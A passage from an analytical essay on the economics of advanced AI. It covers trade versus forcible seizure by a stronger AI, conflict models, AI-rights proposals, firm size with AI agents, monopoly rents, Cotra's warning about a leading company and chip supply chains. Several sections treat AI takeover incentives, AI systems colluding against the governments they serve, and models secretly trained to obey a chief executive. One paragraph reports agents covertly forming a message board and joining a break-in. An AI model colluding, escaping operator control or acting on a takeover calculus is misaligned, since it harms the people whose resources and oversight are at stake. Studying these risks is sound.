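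The larger the AI's absolute advantage, the less energy it saves by trading. At any price, trade saves the AI at most the 20 joules it would spend making the video itself. That is one five-hundredth of the energy the person uses, because the AI is 500 times better at making videos. If the AI becomes ten times better at both jobs, the two can keep trading at the same price, but the AI saves only 1 joule per video and the threshold falls to one in 10,000.

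The example is extreme partly because both sides need energy. An AI short of compute would gain much less by seizing farmland or fuel that it could not turn into chips. Noah Smith used a manufacturing bottleneck to explain why people would keep their jobs, and the same bottleneck would also give an AI less reason to take their resources.

### When taking pays

The general condition is that taking pays when

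*pV* − *C* > *T*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the seized resources are worth to whoever takes them, *C* is the expected cost of the conflict, and *T* is the value of the future trade that the attempt would end. In the example, *V* is 10,000, *T* is 10 and *C* is zero. If the attempt cost 1,000 joules, the AI would need a chance of success above 10.1 percent. If it cost more than 9,990, the AI would do better to trade even if it was certain to win. The same condition applies to a company or government that controls a powerful AI system and uses it to take what others own.

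Economists usually study trade between people whose property is secure, but fewer have studied what happens when it is not. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Jack Hirshleifer wrote that people can make a living by producing useful things or by appropriating what others have produced. He counted wars, lawsuits, strikes and takeover battles as struggles over appropriation.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, survey this work. Its basic tool is a formula for the chance of winning, which Hirshleifer called a technology of conflict. If the two sides have *G*₁ and *G*₂ weapons, the most common version gives the first side a chance of

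*p* = *G*₁ᵐ / (*G*₁ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive superior force is. A side with three times as many weapons wins 75 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 90 percent if *m* is 2, and almost 99 percent if *m* is 4. Defenders often have an advantage, which the formula can represent by weighting each side's weapons. If a defender would win nine out of ten fights between equal forces, an attacker with three times as many weapons wins only 25 percent of the time when *m* is 1.

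The choice of formula matters a great deal when one side is very weak. If the formula uses the ratio of the two forces, a side with no weapons is certain to lose to a side with any. Hirshleifer drew attention to another family of formulas, based on the difference between the forces, in which an unarmed side has some chance. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate any of these formulas from real conflicts, so they are useful for working out which factors affect which outcomes, but they cannot supply the probability that an AI system would win.

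### Why the weaker side may fight harder

Being richer does not always help in these models. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. The richer side gains ground only if conflict is decisive enough. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith give the same explanation in a chapter of the same title in a handbook of experimental economics. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, also found that the side whose resources are more productive can have less power, other things being equal, because it gives up more output for every unit it diverts to weapons. The less productive side therefore has something like a comparative advantage in fighting.

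The side with fewer resources may put a larger share of them into fighting. This is a serious reason to doubt that a very productive AI would easily dominate people, but it depends on how good the AI is at fighting. Suppose an AI system has 99 units of resources and people have 1. Each side divides its units between weapons and production, and the winner takes everything the two have produced. If both sides' weapons are equally effective, suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. People then do best to put their whole unit into weapons, and the AI does best to put in 9 of its units. This gives people a 10 percent chance of winning, although they started with only 1 percent of the resources.

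| Effectiveness of the AI's weapons, per unit spent | People's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Same as people's | 10% |
| 10 times as effective | 3.2% |
| 100 times as effective | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times as effective | 0.3% |

People's advantage from fighting harder disappears when the AI's weapons are about 100 times as effective as theirs. It also disappears when superior force is more decisive. With an *m* of 4, people's chance of winning is 0.9 percent even if both sides' weapons are equally effective. Greater productivity does not change these figures, because it raises the value of the prize and the output given up to make weapons in the same proportion. The paradox of power erodes instead as the AI gets better at fighting, and a system that can design better factories can probably design better weapons too.

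### Replacing a trading partner

The value of seized resources depends on the best use anyone could make of them, not just the AI's own use. The AI could give the person's 10,000 joules to a second AI system, which would supply 500 videos where she supplied one. Even an AI that needed trading partners might therefore prefer to replace the ones it had. People similarly displace other species when they clear a forest to build houses.

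Being able to replace a trading partner also makes continued trade with it less valuable. If the AI can build a better partner in a month, it loses at most a month of trade by getting rid of the old one. Byrnes's chief executive, who hires another copy of itself instead of a child, makes the same choice without harming anyone. The choice becomes dangerous when the copy needs the land or energy that keeps the child alive.

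A system much cleverer than people could also take from them without breaking the law, by persuading them to make one bad bargain after another or selling them something addictive until they had little left. Every trade would be legally voluntary, but Ricardo's guarantee that both sides gain depends on each side knowing what it is giving up.

### What fighting destroys

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so a peaceful division can always, in principle, leave both better off. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, illustrate this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) with a war that either side is equally likely to win and that would destroy 20 percent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than that.

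An even chance is a generous assumption for people facing a much stronger system. The same arithmetic works for worse odds.

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | Least the AI would accept | What people could get in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1–2% |

A settlement is possible in every row, but in the last one people would keep almost nothing. Skaperdas found a similar result in his 1992 model, where two parties without property rights may avoid fighting altogether even though one dominates the other. Peace in this case would keep people alive but would not protect their bargaining power.

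A settlement is also harder to reach when the stronger side starts with less than it could win by fighting. *A Theory of Power Wars*, by Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, concludes that the main cause of war is a mismatch between military and political power. An AI system that could defeat a government but had no legal right to own anything would be an extreme case of this mismatch. People would have to hand over a lot of wealth or authority to make peace more attractive to it than war, and they might refuse.

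People could raise the cost of conflict by threatening to destroy what the AI wanted. Retreating armies have long burned their own crops, and Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could build a system to automatically destroy valuable resources after an AI takeover. The threat works only if the AI cannot disable the system first, which becomes harder to ensure as AI gets better at finding weaknesses in computers.

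*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives several reasons why strong countries seldom invade weaker ones today. Hardly any country is better at everything, and none by a factor of 500. Much of a country's wealth lies in its infrastructure and its people, and an invader would need time and effort to rebuild the infrastructure and win over the people. Invaders also suffer damage, and their own citizens may object. An AI that needed no human workers would lack one of the best of these reasons, since it would gain nothing by keeping a conquered population alive and willing to work.

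Another writer argues from biology that conflicts between unequal parties rarely end in extermination. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. People protect bees, avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. The writer adds that greater ability makes extermination easier but also makes cooperation and avoidance easier, so there is no reason to expect it to favour extermination.

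That last step is doubtful. In the hamburger example, greater ability makes seizing a person's energy more valuable but does not change the value of trading with her. The AI also gets none of her energy by avoiding her. Human indifference is safe for plankton only as long as people do not want what plankton need. The writer concedes that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species whose land people wanted.

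### Whether future trade would be worth more

An attack ends trade for good, so a patient system might hold back to keep the future gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein use this reasoning to propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue those who damage what they own.

The argument begins with current law, under which a company can delete or retrain any AI system it owns. A system with goals of its own would therefore expect its owners to shut it down, and people would expect it to resist. In the argument's example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets more by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

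A right not to be deleted might not solve the problem, because it only moves value from people to the AI. To keep the AI from rebelling, people must leave it with more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. They will honour the right only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. If there is 5,000 to divide, people can meet both conditions, for example by keeping 3,500 and giving the AI 1,500. If there is only 3,999, no division meets both.

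A treaty not to fight would not help either, because no court would be left to punish the winner for breaking it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose small contracts that ordinary courts can enforce, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. They assume that each contract creates new value of 3 for each side. After 1,667 contracts, a side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking, and it can keep trading.

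Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains as worth less, and write that including it would generally just require more contracts. That is true only if the discount is small. Suppose there is a fixed chance after each contract that trade ends, perhaps because the AI no longer needs people. If that chance is one in 1,000, the expected total from trade is 3,000, however long the two sides are willing to wait. Trade beats the 5,000 from attacking only if the chance is below six in 10,000. If the parties trade once a day, the chance that trade ends within a year must be less than about 20 percent.

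The comparison also treats seizure as a single gain and trade as a continuing one, although seized land, power stations and chips would keep producing too. If they earned the AI more than 3 in the time each contract took, trade would never catch up. The hamburger example works this way, since every video the person makes saves the AI 10 joules but uses 10,000 that the AI could have had.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain why patience can make war more likely. Winning a war can change the balance of power far into the future, which a series of short-term settlements does not, so a party that cares enough about the future may fight even though settling would leave it better off in the short term. Herrera and colleagues also find that looking ahead usually makes the players in their model more aggressive. Future trade is a strong reason for peace if most of the gain comes from something people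 will continue to do, but a weak one if it comes mostly from resources that an attacker could keep.

Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal depends on people having something to offer. Following Noah Smith, they argue that an AI short of compute might keep hiring people even if it did every job better. An AI short of energy, however, would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply. They also argue that a more capable AI gives up more by doing routine work itself, so trade with people can become more valuable as AI improves. This is true if the AI improves mainly at other kinds of work. If it improves equally at everything, trading for a video in the earlier example always saves it half the resources it would use to make one. But a tenfold improvement raises the number of videos it could make with the person's energy from 500 to 5,000.

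Evidence from India and Israel supports the idea that trade encourages peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious violence today, and Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. But both cases involve people trading with people, and neither side could have replaced the other with a machine.

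Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side has to trust the other not to attack first. If trading is worth 6,000 to each side and being the only one to attack is worth 5,000, a side should trade if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50 percent. If trading is worth only 5,001, it should attack if it thinks that chance is above about one in 1,000. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by making people's peaceful intentions clear. They would not give AI systems rights to improve or copy themselves, or broad rights to privacy, because a hidden or sudden increase in power could destroy that trust.

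Their argument concerns systems of moderate power, which could do people great harm but could also lose. They concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, because it could win while losing almost nothing and would have no use for human work. They think only an extremely powerful system would be in that position. The hamburger example suggests that much less power might be enough, since an AI with only a moderate chance of winning would already have reason to attack if it valued people's resources far more than their work and expected to lose little by failing.

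### Who else might respond

Governments, companies and other AI systems might also punish an AI that attacked people. Suppose the AI in the hamburger example has a 90 percent chance of seizing the person's 10,000 joules, but owns 100,000 joules that others might confiscate in response. Seizure would gain it 9,000 joules on average, while trade would save it 10. If the chance of confiscation is above about 9 percent, the AI does better to leave the person alone, even though she has little chance of defending herself and her work is worth little to it. If the AI still relies on outsiders for chips or electricity, they could also punish it by cutting off supplies.

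A growing gap between AI and people does not by itself weaken this protection, as long as no one system gets far ahead of the others. Rival systems might defend human property because a system that seized it could take theirs next. But they might also agree to divide it among themselves, since rules that protect AI systems from one another need not protect people. Salib and Goldstein set this question aside by treating all AI systems as a single player. They think this may be realistic, because copies with identical goals could act together and the first general system might discourage investment in rivals.

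People already live among others who could overpower them, and they are safe mostly because third parties would intervene. Skaperdas (2003) argues that societies cannot eliminate appropriation, but can move it from the battlefield into politics and the courts, where it does much less damage. Most people could not defend their homes against an army, but they do not have to, because the army answers to a government that must itself answer to others. People would be equally safe from a much stronger AI system only if somebody could still make it, or whoever controlled it, obey the same rules.

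## Whether specialization inside one company spreads power

Rules are easier to enforce on the controller of a very strong AI system if other people control systems nearly as good. Drexler's collection of AI services and the market of agents in *Economy of Minds* both divide work among many specialized systems, but whether they also divide power depends on who owns those systems.

Suppose a company runs a thousand AI agents, each built for a different job, from drafting contracts to scheduling lorries. If the contract agent stops working, the company can restart it, retrain it or replace it with a copy. Now suppose each agent belongs to a different person. The company has to pay every owner, and any owner without a close competitor can raise her price or refuse to sell. The agents do the same work in both cases, but the company needs the owners' consent only in the second.

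Specialization inside a company staffed by people spreads some power. The company may have one owner, but its engineers and clerks own their skills and can take them elsewhere. They can also strike or refuse an order they think is illegal. If the owner replaces them with AI agents, the company can keep the same departments and job titles even though nobody inside it can refuse the owner anything.

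### Teams of people against copies of one model

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model how AI could change the size and make-up of firms. All three work at Google DeepMind. Their main example has 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are good at getting others to work together. If a firm's members average *a* at coding and *b* at writing, its competence is

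2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Competence here is the harmonic mean of the skill scores, so one weak score lowers it sharply. A coder alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence, because people with uneven skills fit together like pieces of a mosaic.

Copies of one AI model have the same strengths and gaps, so they gain nothing from being combined in this way. Imas and colleagues start with a model that scores 1.69 at both skills, which is the average competence of the 14 people when each works alone. A team of any number of copies also has a competence of 1.69. A team of coders and writers is still about three times as competent as the AI, even though the AI does as well as the average person in an individual test.

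The group also tested 100 real people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026). A person's score in one subject hardly predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs. The first finding is surprising because psychologists have found for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If most people's abilities are more even than these results suggest, employers will gain less from matching people carefully.

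### What limits the size of a firm

In the model, competence determines how much each worker produces at a given firm size, and a separate score for coordination determines how large the firm should be. In a firm of *m* workers with competence *L* and average coordination *y*, output per worker is

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

The second factor is the gain from dividing the work more finely, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. The third reflects how well people work together. When *y* is below 1, this factor shrinks as the firm grows, because members have more colleagues to keep up with, and messages lose detail as they pass from one person to the next. Output per worker is highest when

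*m* = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1

Coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so their output per worker is highest in a firm of six. The AI that matches the average person scores 0.78, and its best firm size is about seven copies. The best size rises to 34 at a score of 0.95 and to 174 at 0.99. At 1 or above there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Once the gains from dividing work have levelled off, having ten times as many agents lowers output per agent by about 11 percent at a score of 0.95 but raises it by about 12 percent at 1.05.

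Imas and colleagues model two markets, one very large and one small. They measure wages in units of the cost of running one copy of the AI, and assume that people can earn 0.25 units outside these markets.

| AI available | Skill scores | Coordination | All-AI firms in the large market | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Matches the average person | 1.69 | 0.78 | About 7 copies | 2.90 | 1.30 |
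| Beats everyone at both skills | 12 | 0.78 | About 7 copies | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Coordinates better than anyone | 1.69 | 1.60 | One giant firm | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Does both | 12 | 1.05 | One giant firm | 0.27 | 0.25 |

AI that is merely average cuts specialists' pay by 30 percent without putting anyone out of work, because firms can run as many copies as they like, so specialists are no longer scarce. Making the AI far better at coding and writing lowers pay much further, but firms don't grow larger unless coordination improves. If its copies work together well enough, even an AI with modest skills can take over the large market as one enormous firm. Some human firms survive in the small market because it can't absorb enough output to make a firm that large worthwhile.

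People can lose their jobs well before AI reaches that threshold. In a variation where people can earn 1 elsewhere and the AI scores 4 at both skills, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. All-AI firms of about 11 copies then become cheaper than human firms, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

AI agents still seem to be well below a score of 1. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord (2026) that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team would increase its output by only 39 to 60 percent. This understates the value of large teams because it leaves out the benefit of finishing sooner. Imas and colleagues also cite tests in which groups of agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks, often because they lost information during handoffs. Noam Brown, a researcher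 at OpenAI, attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

Agents sometimes coordinate when nobody wants them to. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a shared store of software, turned it into a message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When agents behave like this, the company running them has less control over them than it thought, but employees, customers and the public don't gain any control over the company.

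### Who owns the AI that every firm rents

Even if all-AI firms work best with seven copies of the AI, power could still be concentrated, because ten thousand small firms might all depend on one company for their workers. Imas and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility. It assumes that anyone can rent the AI for what it costs to run, so no developer can raise the price or refuse to supply it.

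Suppose one company owned the only such AI and rented it to everyone at the same price. In the large market, no buyer will pay more than 0.3 for a unit of output, and demand rises in a straight line as the price falls. The owner would earn the most by setting the rent so that the price of output was halfway between the cost of producing it and 0.3.

| | AI that matches the average person | AI that beats everyone at both skills |
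|---|---|---|
| Copies in the best all-AI firm | About 7 | About 7 |
| Output per copy | 4.9 | 35.2 |
| Rent per copy if it equals the running cost | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rent per copy if one company owns the AI | 1.24 | 5.78 |

The firms look the same in both columns, but the owner's mark-up rises from 24 percent to 478 percent. Expensive AI would help the human specialists who compete with it. They could earn about 2.26 instead of 0.39, but the owner could take most of that away by lowering the AI's price.

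Production can also be concentrated without giving a firm much power over its customers. In the model, even the giant firm makes no profit, because an outsider could rent the same AI and replace it. Imas and colleagues list competition among AI providers, regulation and limited capacity among the things that might prevent a single giant firm from forming. Competition among providers would also matter in an economy of tiny firms, because it would give them other places to rent AI workers from.

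The human team's advantage also depends on the assumption that firms can rent only one kind of AI. A developer could train one model with the coders' scores and another with the writers'. If both coordinated as well as the average AI and cost as much to run, a seven-copy firm using them in equal numbers would produce 14.7 units per copy, compared with 13.8 per worker in the best firm of human coders and writers. A single owner could therefore also have mosaic intelligence by training models that are bad at different things.

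New companies already seem to be getting by with fewer people. Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning studied venture-backed American start-ups, and *AI-Native Firms* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes their results. Start-ups built around AI have 25 percent fewer employees than others of the same age in the same industry, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers are each about 15 percent lower. Their valuations are similar, so they are worth about a third more per employee. Imas and colleagues think this fits what their model predicts when AI is skilled but coordinates poorly.

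Smaller start-ups could spread power if they let more people start companies. But their founders depend less on employees and, if they rent their AI, more on whoever supplies it. Alex Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects market structure or employment, so falling pay may be an earlier warning than changes in the number or size of firms.

### Knowledge that only local people have

Economies also have many owners because useful knowledge is scattered, which was Hayek's reason for leaving decisions to the people who have it. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens this case for decentralization because it can turn local knowledge into a form a central owner can use, and can process far more of it than a human head office could.

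An AI system that learns what a manager knows can shift bargaining power from her to the company, even if the work stays the same. Suppose a restaurant in a chain earns $100,000 a year under a manager who knows which suppliers are reliable and which evenings will be busy. Under a newcomer it would earn $70,000, so the manager can bargain for up to $30,000 a year more than a newcomer would get. If an AI system uses orders, messages and bookings to learn most of what she knows, the restaurant might earn $95,000 under a newcomer who uses the system. The manager can then bargain for up to $5,000 more. The chain also has less reason to sell the restaurant to her or let her run it as she likes.

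Local ownership makes more sense when knowledge is hard to record, goes out of date before head office can use it, or takes work to acquire. A restaurant manager who expects the chain to take whatever she learns has little reason to look for a better supplier, so the chain may do better to give her a share in the restaurant. AI removes this reason for sharing ownership only if it can find the supplier without her.

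Rival companies can keep their knowledge from each other more easily than the manager can keep knowledge from an employer. Two law firms can refuse to share their clients' files, but an employer usually has a right to see the records its employees create. AI may therefore centralize knowledge within companies long before it does so across them. But a large company that absorbs smaller ones also acquires their records, so this protection lasts only while the companies remain separate.

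### When separate owners use similar agents

Separate ownership does not guarantee competition either. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of how AI agents might change markets, describes experiments in which pricing programs working for different sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level. It also cites evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Customers may pay prices like those a cartel would set, even when they can choose among many sellers.

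One explanation is that the programs stop experimenting too soon. Each learns that cutting prices is unprofitable and doesn't try it often enough to discover when it would be profitable. Forcing the programs to experiment more brings prices closer to the competitive level, so regulation might help. But future agents may have more reliable ways to collude. If two agents can read each other's code, each can check that the other will cooperate if it does, so they can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. They could use this ability to keep a peace agreement or to fix prices.

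Agents that buy on people's behalf create a different problem when they share the same errors. They will sometimes misjudge what their owners want, but Hadfield and Koh point out that these mistakes do little harm to market prices if they are independent and cancel out. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents each misjudge a product's value by around 10 percent, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be off by about 0.1 percent. If all the agents run on one model that overrates the product by 10 percent, the average is off by 10 percent, and a seller who knows about the bias can exploit it. A developer could also build in such a bias on purpose and influence what millions of people buy without owning any shops.

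AI agents could also make markets more competitive. A shopper's agent can compare far more offers than a person has the patience to read, which makes it harder for sellers to overcharge. Hadfield and Koh do not predict which effect will be larger, and treat much of this as an open question for economists.

Even in a competitive market, the owner of a better agent could get better terms. Hadfield and Koh cite bargaining experiments in which some AI agents got much better deals than others. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling's point that you can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than you are. People can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's. If both sides choose very stubborn agents, they may fail to reach deals that would have helped both. If one developer keeps the best negotiator for itself, everyone who deals with it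 has to use a worse one.

### Whether to sell the best model

A developer with the best model can sell access to it or keep it for its own use. Suppose an hour of using the best model is worth $100 to a law firm, an hour of using the second-best is worth $90, and the second-best developer charges $10 an hour. The leader can then charge up to $20 an hour. If the leader also charged $10, a firm it refused to serve would lose only $10 an hour by using the second-best model instead. Close competition limits both what the leader can gain by raising its price and the harm it can do by withholding its model.

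If the second-best model is worth only $30 an hour, the leader can charge up to $80. A larger lead makes a refusal to sell more harmful, but it also makes selling more profitable, so a large lead alone is not a reason to withhold a model. The leader should withhold the model only if its own use of it is worth more than customers will pay.

One such use would be to compete with those customers. If the developer opened its own law practice, it could earn the whole $100 an hour, less the cost of winning clients, satisfying regulators and doing whatever the lawyers had been doing. The developer does better to replace law firms if that cost is below $20 an hour, and to sell to them at $80 if it is above. According to 新智元, Sol Messing, who works on AI evaluation at Google DeepMind, told readers of the new paper to ask whether AI can open a law firm rather than whether it can pass the bar exam.

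The tests that Imas and colleagues collected suggest that this was still difficult in the first part of 2026. On an evaluation covering banking, consulting, law and medicine, models reached 67 percent on self-contained tasks but only 24 percent on work with many steps. AI systems that ran shops in 2025 also did worse over time unless people built a lot of support around them. Such results give developers a reason to sell to established businesses, which can supply what the models lack. But they are poor evidence about later models, because models have been improving fastest at longer tasks.

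A developer's most valuable use of its own model may be research into the next one. A chip that serves a customer cannot run the developer's experiments at the same time, so the developer sells less access as its research becomes more valuable. It could gain an advantage by selling some access at a high price and using most of its chips itself, without withholding the model entirely.

### Cotra's warning

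Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks private research could make one company more powerful than a government (*Could a company overpower nations?*, 2026). She expects people to increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already need it to repair flaws that other AI systems can find, and auditors and armies may come to need it as well. She calls this extremely precarious, partly because AI systems on opposing sides might have goals of their own and cooperate against the governments they serve. Even if they did not, one company might get far ahead of the others. When she wrote in June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years, and she considered ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable.

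She expects that to change if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead, and some measure of its models' ability doubles every year. Its models are then about 19 percent better than its competitors'. If everyone's progress speeds up until ability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes its models eight times as good. At some point nobody else's AI might be good enough to defend against the leader's, and people would have to rely on the leader's own system to protect them from it.

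The leader could then sell its AI to the government, whose police and armed forces would come to depend on a single supplier. If the company had secretly trained the AI to obey its chief executive, Cotra thinks the government would in effect be run by double agents. The company could instead keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American military. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) also considers the possibility that AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

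The close race of 2024 to 2026 is good evidence that customers could switch developers during those years. It doesn't refute Cotra's warning, which is about how much a small lead would be worth if progress became much faster. But the lead might shrink as progress accelerated. Competitors could learn from the leader's published work, hire its staff or copy its methods. The leader also couldn't make full use of faster research if it had to wait months for new chips or for the results of slow experiments.

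Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide some protection because their developers cannot take them back. Their value as a fallback depends on how fast the leading models improve. If an open model is six months behind, the leading model is about 40 percent more capable when ability doubles every year and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. Even in the second case, the open model could still draft contracts and keep accounts, but it might be useless for finding an attack that the leading model had designed. Open models may therefore protect people's ability to earn a living for much longer than they protect a government's ability to defend itself.

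### Requiring developers to sell what they use

Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. A company could then no longer keep the strongest AI secret while everyone else relied on something weaker. Competitors could use the model to catch up, and governments could use it to look for threats from the company that made it.

To be effective, the rule would also have to limit prices, reserve some capacity for outsiders and set a deadline for selling each new model. Without a price limit, a company could obey the rule and charge a million dollars an hour. It could also offer a fair price but sell very little. If it has enough chips to run a million copies and uses 900,000 itself, it has nine times as much AI labour as all its customers combined, even though everyone has the same model. And if ability doubles every month, a company that uses each model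 privately for a month before selling it will always have AI twice as capable as its customers'.

A harder problem is that some models may be too dangerous to sell to everyone. Cotra's first example of why people need AI for protection is that it can find weaknesses in important software, which is also a reason not to sell it to criminals. A company that used such a model to repair software before releasing the model would break the rule. Regulators could let the company sell only to approved customers at first, but whoever approved them would then decide which companies and governments could defend themselves.

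Selling the model to everyone would also leave everyone dependent on the company. The army could buy the same AI as its competitors and still lose access whenever the company chose, or find that the AI followed the company's orders. Cotra therefore also proposes requiring companies to train their AI to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train it otherwise. An outside body would check that companies were following both rules. If one company gets far ahead, neither proposal is much use without the other, because the first does more to widen access and the second does more to limit the company's control.

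Cotra considered trying to keep several companies at the same level instead. She thinks this would be hard to arrange, and that a closer race would leave developers less time to make their systems safe. Competition protects customers from any one developer, but may make it more likely that all developers lose control of what they build.

One reader thought governments were more likely to take over the leading companies, wholly or in part, and then decide what values the AI should have and who could use it. That would keep a chief executive from overpowering the state, but it would also give control of the AI to the people who control the police and the army. Officials who no longer needed the cooperation of soldiers, clerks and engineers would be harder to restrain.

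## How long AI depends on chips, energy and factories run by others

A company or government that no longer needed clerks and engineers would still need chips and electricity. General-purpose AI might design a better chip factory, but somebody has to pour the concrete and install the machines. How much power this gives the people and companies who do such work depends on how easily the AI's owner could get what they provide elsewhere and how long the owner could manage without it.

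### From lithography machine to data centre

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California and pays other companies to make them. Production starts with lithography machines, which print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that can print the finest circuits, which they do with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML buys the mirrors for these machines from Zeiss in Germany. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses the machines to make dies, the bare processors cut from each wafer. TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's advanced chipmaking, according to the research group Epoch AI.

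AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC joins the memory to the dies in a step called advanced packaging, mostly using a method it calls CoWoS. A finished chip ships about 16 weeks after TSMC makes the die and 8 weeks after packaging. It then goes into a data-centre server.

| Step | Main suppliers | Alternatives |
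|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US), more than 85% of the market | Google, Amazon, AMD (all US) |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None on sale |
| Advanced dies | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Almost none beyond these three |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Intel and Amkor (US), UMC (Taiwan) |
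| Electricity | Local grids and power stations | Many, but slow to build |

A buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google or Amazon still depends on TSMC, because TSMC makes their chips too.

### What is in short supply

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced dies. AI companies that wanted more dies could outbid the makers of phones and laptops. To get more packaging and memory, they had to wait for new factories, because they already used nearly all of the supply.

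By 2026 dies were scarce too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes a shift from shortages of packaging and power to a shortage of silicon, especially from TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that TSMC's two most advanced processes and its packaging were still short of capacity in the third quarter. Dell expected a severe memory shortage to last until 2027, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026).

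TSMC's packaging capacity rose from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 at the end of 2025. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts it at 130,000 by the end of 2026, with a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Capacity has doubled about once a year for three years but still falls short of demand. TSMC's chief executive called it "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. New packaging plants take three years to reach full output, and TSMC may raise its prices by up to 20 percent. Nvidia has reserved more than half the capacity, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, so the shortage strengthens the largest buyer as well as the seller.

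Electricity comes from many more suppliers. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts. At that rate, a one-gigawatt power station could run roughly 670,000 chips. A developer can build its own power station if the local grid is full, but that takes years.

Suppliers also differ in how soon their refusal to sell would hurt an AI company. A data centre stops at once without electricity, but it can run for years without new chips. If a company with 100,000 chips could buy no more, and 5 percent of its remaining chips failed each year, it would still have about 77,000 after five years. A competitor that started with the same number and doubled it every year would have 3.2 million. Chipmakers therefore have a lot of power over who leads in AI, but much less over what a company does with the chips it already has.

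### When governments cut off supplies

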